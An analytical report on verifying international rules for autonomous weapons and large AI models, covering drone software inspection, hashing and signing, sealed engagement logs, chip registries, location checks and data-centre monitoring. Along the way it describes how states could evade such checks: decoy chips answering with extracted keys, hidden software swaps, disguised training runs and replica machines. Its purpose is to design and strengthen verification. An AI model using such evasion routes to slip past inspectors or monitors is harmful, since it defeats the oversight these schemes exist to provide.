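In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) tried to address what he saw as a shortage of practical methods. He proposed that inspectors examine only the parts of a drone that matter to the rule, such as the weapon release, and trace where those parts get their commands. They would treat everything else as a sealed box that might contain AI. The drone would pass if the order to fire could come only from a person.

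This plan lets the owner keep most of its software secret. But Mittelsteadt acknowledged that few existing weapons divide this neatly. He would also allow designs in which AI supplies a target's coordinates and a person gives the order to fire.

Inspectors could instead look for AI chips. Mittelsteadt suggested this only as a first pass, because ordinary processors can run AI too, especially on small drones. Finding a chip also doesn't show what it is used for, because one that helps a drone avoid trees may be able to help it choose a tank to attack.

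A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check than a ban on autonomy alone. Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible from outside. But about 40 countries have armed drones and won't give them up soon. If a treaty allows remote control and forbids autonomy, the same drone can be legal or illegal depending on its software. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that conversion to autonomy could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch".

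### Inspecting 20 drones out of 100

Suppose a country has 100 drones and has loaded forbidden software on five of them. Inspectors choose 20 at random, and we generously assume they can recognise the forbidden software whenever they see it. They miss the violation only if all five bad drones are among the 80 they didn't choose, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 68%

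To raise that to 95%, they would have to inspect 45 drones.

The 68% applies only to the software that was on the drones during the visit, because the owner can upload a new version to all 100 as soon as the inspectors leave. A clean result from a tank inspection would remain useful for months, because new tanks take a long time to build.

A state could cheat more effectively by keeping the forbidden version on a server until a war starts. Inspectors would then find no violation even if they examined all 100 drones, because none would have that version installed yet. Altmann concludes that nobody can confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack by itself.

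### Signed software and witnessed tests

Inspectors can at least use hashes to make software changes easier to notice. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. In Mittelsteadt's example, the hash of the Book of Genesis is 64 characters long. Altering one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its hash. An inspector could record the hash of a drone's software and compare it with a new hash a year later to see whether the software had changed, without keeping a copy of the software.

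Software signing adds another check. The developer marks each approved version with a secret key, and the drone runs only versions with a valid mark. Phones and computers already use both techniques.

Hashes would make witnessed tests much more useful to allies. A British engineer who watches a Norwegian trial can see that the drone stops when its operator recalls it, but can't see whether it has another mode. The trial also covers only one version of the software. If the engineer records that version's hash, a unit can check before a mission that its drones are running the software that passed.

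Neither technique stops a government from cheating, because whoever holds the signing key can sign a forbidden version. A drone could also store a clean copy for inspectors while running something else. AUKUS engineers have retrained recognition software in flight, so even an honest ally's recorded hash could be out of date within minutes. A new hash would show that the software changed but not whether the change matters.

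Gubrud and Altmann put more hope in detecting the tests a rival would have to run. They expected a capable autonomous weapon to need long trials without human control, which would be hard to hide on a large scale. Observers might notice reactions too fast for a person, or a swarm splitting into more groups than it could plausibly have operators. These signs would justify asking questions but wouldn't be proof. A government could also do some of the testing in simulation.

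### A sealed record of each attack

Since inspectors can't rule out autonomy in advance, Gubrud and Altmann proposed a five-step scheme for checking afterwards whether a person ordered each attack.

1. The control station records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and who was responsible.
2. A "glass box", a recorder whose design is public, stores a hash of that record and the time of the order.
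3. The station sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors from an international body periodically collect the hashes and times, while the state keeps the records themselves.
5. Months later, the inspectors ask for some of the records, chosen at random or because an attack looked suspicious, and check that each still matches its hash.

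The order must come before the shot, and the station's hash on the weapon shows that the station and the weapon were in contact. If someone alters the record later, the hashes won't match.

The times stored with the hashes would show anyone who stole the collected data how many attacks a force made and when. Gubrud and Altmann say a thief would get only gibberish, but that is true only of the hashes. The records that inspectors request could also reveal how well the weapon's cameras work, which is one reason Altmann would have inspectors wait up to about a year before asking for them.

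A bigger weakness is that a log can show that somebody gave the order, but not that they thought about it first. A government could also leave the recording boxes off some weapons and deny firing them.

Drones that destroy themselves in an attack are harder to check because their glass box is lost with them. Altmann proposes that they send their data back just before impact. But jamming can cut the link, and drones most need autonomy when they lose their link. Inspectors would then have to decide whether a missing record meant cheating or jamming.

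Altmann expects the cost to be negligible, because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks and hashing software is widely used. But in 2024, 11 years after the first proposal, he wrote that the scheme still needed development, testing and a systematic study of how states might cheat. There is no public sign that any armed force has adopted it.

### Rules on large AI models

Large models are easier to check in one way, because training one takes thousands of chips for months, and chips, unlike software, can't be sent over the internet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into showing that a state's declared work is what the state claims and follows the rules, that its known data centres aren't doing anything else, and that it has no hidden ones.

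Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence, each of which might eventually be enough by itself to check compliance. Three are technical: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. They expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

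None of this would cover most AI on the battlefield. Baker and colleagues note that small systems may often be enough for narrow military tasks. A summary of *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says that detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons face severe political challenges. Chip-based checks are better suited to promises about the largest models, such as a promise to test them for dangerous cyber skills before using them widely.

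| Method | State of development in 2026 | What it could miss | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Inventory reports from some data centres | Chips sold or smuggled before it began | Who owns how many chips, and where |
| Location check | Optional Nvidia software and research prototypes | A decoy that answers for a chip somebody has moved | Usually only the country or region |
| On-site inspection | In use for exports | Staged equipment, and changes after the visit | Equipment, layout and some records |
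| Power and activity monitoring | Usable with cooperative owners | Training disguised as other work | When the centre is busy, and roughly with what |
| Network tap that stores hashes | A detailed design | A hidden cable, or a disk that somebody carries out | Very little, if it works as designed |
| Proof of training | Research protocols | Training on undeclared chips | Little more than whether the claim is true |

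### Finding the chips

A registry would track every advanced chip from the factory to a data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this is feasible for new chips because so few companies can make them. For example, only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to their owners, but identified the buildings housing only about 15% of them. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies apply from about 758 H100s. At the same rate, a data centre with that many chips would use about 0.76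 megawatts, so inspectors would need sales records or an informant to find it.

Nuclear inspectors have had similar trouble. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) notes that an inspection system designed for declared sites repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The weapons programmes involved all ended or were discovered before they produced a bomb, but a hidden data centre is much easier to build than a hidden enrichment plant.

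Once a chip is on the register, its owner can show roughly where it is by answering a signal quickly. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so if a reply takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most

150t kilometres

from the server that sent the signal. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is no more than 750 km away, which rules out mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. A slow reply is ambiguous, because the network may just be busy.

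*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a prototype that applies this idea to cloud chips, using replies from 169 measuring points around the world. One reply was physically impossible, apparently because that point's registered location was wrong, and the method discarded it. The prototype can disprove a false claim about a chip's location, but can't identify the exact building. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure device that would certify that it was in a permitted area without disclosing where.

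The main way to cheat is to extract the secret key a chip uses to identify itself, then leave a decoy device in Singapore that uses the key to respond in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried to prevent this by identifying chips from tiny manufacturing differences. They tested 24 Nvidia H200s and recognised the right chip 98.8% of the time from one attempt and every time from the better of two.

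Each fingerprint took about 2.9 seconds to compute, which is a problem for a method that measures milliseconds. If a smuggler ran the calculation 1% faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would allow the chip to be up to 4,350 km farther away, more than the distance from Singapore to Shanghai. Tee and Happel recognise this danger. They also haven't shown that the fingerprints stay the same as chips age, travel or heat up, or that they can distinguish a million chips as reliably as 24.

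### Will chipmakers build location checks in?

A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to have a way to check whether advanced chips have gone to forbidden destinations. It was a candidate for inclusion in the annual defence bill but had not become law by early December. Nvidia's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

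Foster has an interest in the bill, and Nvidia never put this in writing. But The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that the company has already developed optional software that can indicate which country a chip is in. Basic location checks are therefore feasible, though a version that can withstand a government may not be.

Estimates of how long this would take differ. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think it could be ready in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two to four years. The estimates may differ because they assume different opponents. A check that makes smuggling more expensive is useful for export controls even if some smugglers beat it, but a treaty partner would want protection against cheating by a state.

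Security is a reasonable worry. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the proposal to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access. A researcher found a major flaw in that chip in 1994. Supporters reply in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the text does not require a kill switch or any feature that disables chips outside a permitted area. A chip that only reports its location is much less dangerous than one that strangers can turn off, but any new feature gives hackers another target.

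Exporters might be able to avoid location signals altogether, because the bill also accepts inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which could give owners time to move hardware. Even a surprise visit can fail, since smugglers have put copied serial numbers on other machines. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment alleging that the machines were non-working replicas and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

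Inspectors should therefore confirm that the machines run and that the people are who they say they are. Avellar and Grunewald would have inspectors visit only when a cheap location check or a video tour had raised doubts. They would also let inspectors order the owner to return a few randomly chosen chips at short notice, which the owner would find difficult if the chips were in another country.

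### Checking what the chips are doing

Confirming a data centre's location does not show whether it is training a forbidden model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 technical ways to monitor or restrict chips and found that those most needed for a treaty are the least mature.

One of the methods closer to being ready for use is software that recognises AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari cites a system that was 95% accurate, but only where data centre owners cooperated. If ten of a centre's 1,000 jobs were training runs it should have declared, and the software classified about 95% of both kinds of job correctly, it would flag about 59 jobs, of which only nine or ten would be training runs. Nobody has systematically tested the software against owners who disguise their work.

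Power meters give less detail, and high electricity use may come from climate models or financial simulations rather than AI. A counter inside each chip could measure how much computing the chip does. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but they are meant for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that developing secure versions would take 18 months to four years, and getting them into enough chips would take another four years.

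Network taps could work with chips that companies have already sold. Harack and colleagues proposed recording all the traffic that crosses a data centre's boundary. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device to do this. The device hashes everything that goes in or out. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data. A passive splitter in the optical cable gives the owner a copy of what the inspector receives, so the owner can confirm that nothing else is leaking. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random, and the owner must supply the matching data to a secure facility that checks it without showing it to the inspector.

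With 3,200 random checks, an inspector has a 96% chance of catching an owner who falsifies one record in 1,000, however large the data centre is. But if the owner falsifies only 1,000 records out of a billion, the same number of checks has a 0.3% chance of finding one. Random checks are therefore likely to expose a large secret project but would probably miss one short plan for an attack.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it harder to send out the results of secret computing, but wouldn't prevent the computing itself. Someone would still have to guard the building, because an extra cable or a disk in an employee's bag would bypass the device. Owners must also be able to repeat a computation closely enough to show that it produced the recorded output, but large models don't always give the same output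 twice.

Proofs of training address a different lie, a false account of how a company trained a model. The company saves copies of the model at intervals during training and gives the inspector hashes of those copies and the training data. The inspector picks an interval, and a secure computer that both sides trust repeats that part of the training. If the result matches the next saved copy closely enough, the inspector learns that this part of the account is true without seeing the model or the data. But a match doesn't show that the model is safe, or that the company hasn't trained another one elsewhere.

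Building a computer that both rivals trust may be the hardest part, since each will suspect the other of hiding something in the hardware. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that protecting secrets also leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more checks.

Relying on whistleblowers requires no new hardware, and it works best against large projects. If 1,000 people know about a violation and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one does is 99%. If only 20 people know, it is under 10%. Training a secret frontier model may involve many people, but a small team could write the software that switches a drone to autonomous mode. In a country that imprisons informants, each person would be much less likely to report a violation.

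### What allies could adopt first

Allies should probably start by recording the hash of each software version they test and checking before operations that the software in use matches it. Hashing is cheap and familiar, reveals almost nothing about the software, and would prevent a unit from relying on test results for a different version. It offers limited protection against a determined cheat, but that matters less among allies.

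Shared engagement logs could come next. Oktenli wants coalition systems to record whose authority threshold applied to each strike. If the allies gave hashes of those records to a body they all trust, none could edit its log undetected after a friendly fire accident. Altmann suggests a similar arrangement, with a trusted intermediary, as a confidence-building measure before any treaty exists. Allies may hesitate because a record they can't secretly change could embarrass them or support a prosecution.

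No public NATO or AUKUS document seems to commit members to either measure, though some may use hashes and signed software internally. Checks on chips have gone further, since the United States already requires certain foreign data centres to keep inventories and report twice a year. But it makes these demands as an exporter, and allied governments may be less willing to accept them if American data centres aren't subject to similar checks.

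From 2007 Britain and Norway, both NATO members, worked out how inspectors could confirm that a nuclear warhead had been dismantled without learning its design, and they rehearsed the procedure on a mock weapon. Allies could test engagement logs in the same way by putting glass boxes on a few drones during an exercise. One country's engineers would try to forge a record or fire without an operator, and another's would try to catch them using only the hashes and the records they were allowed to request.
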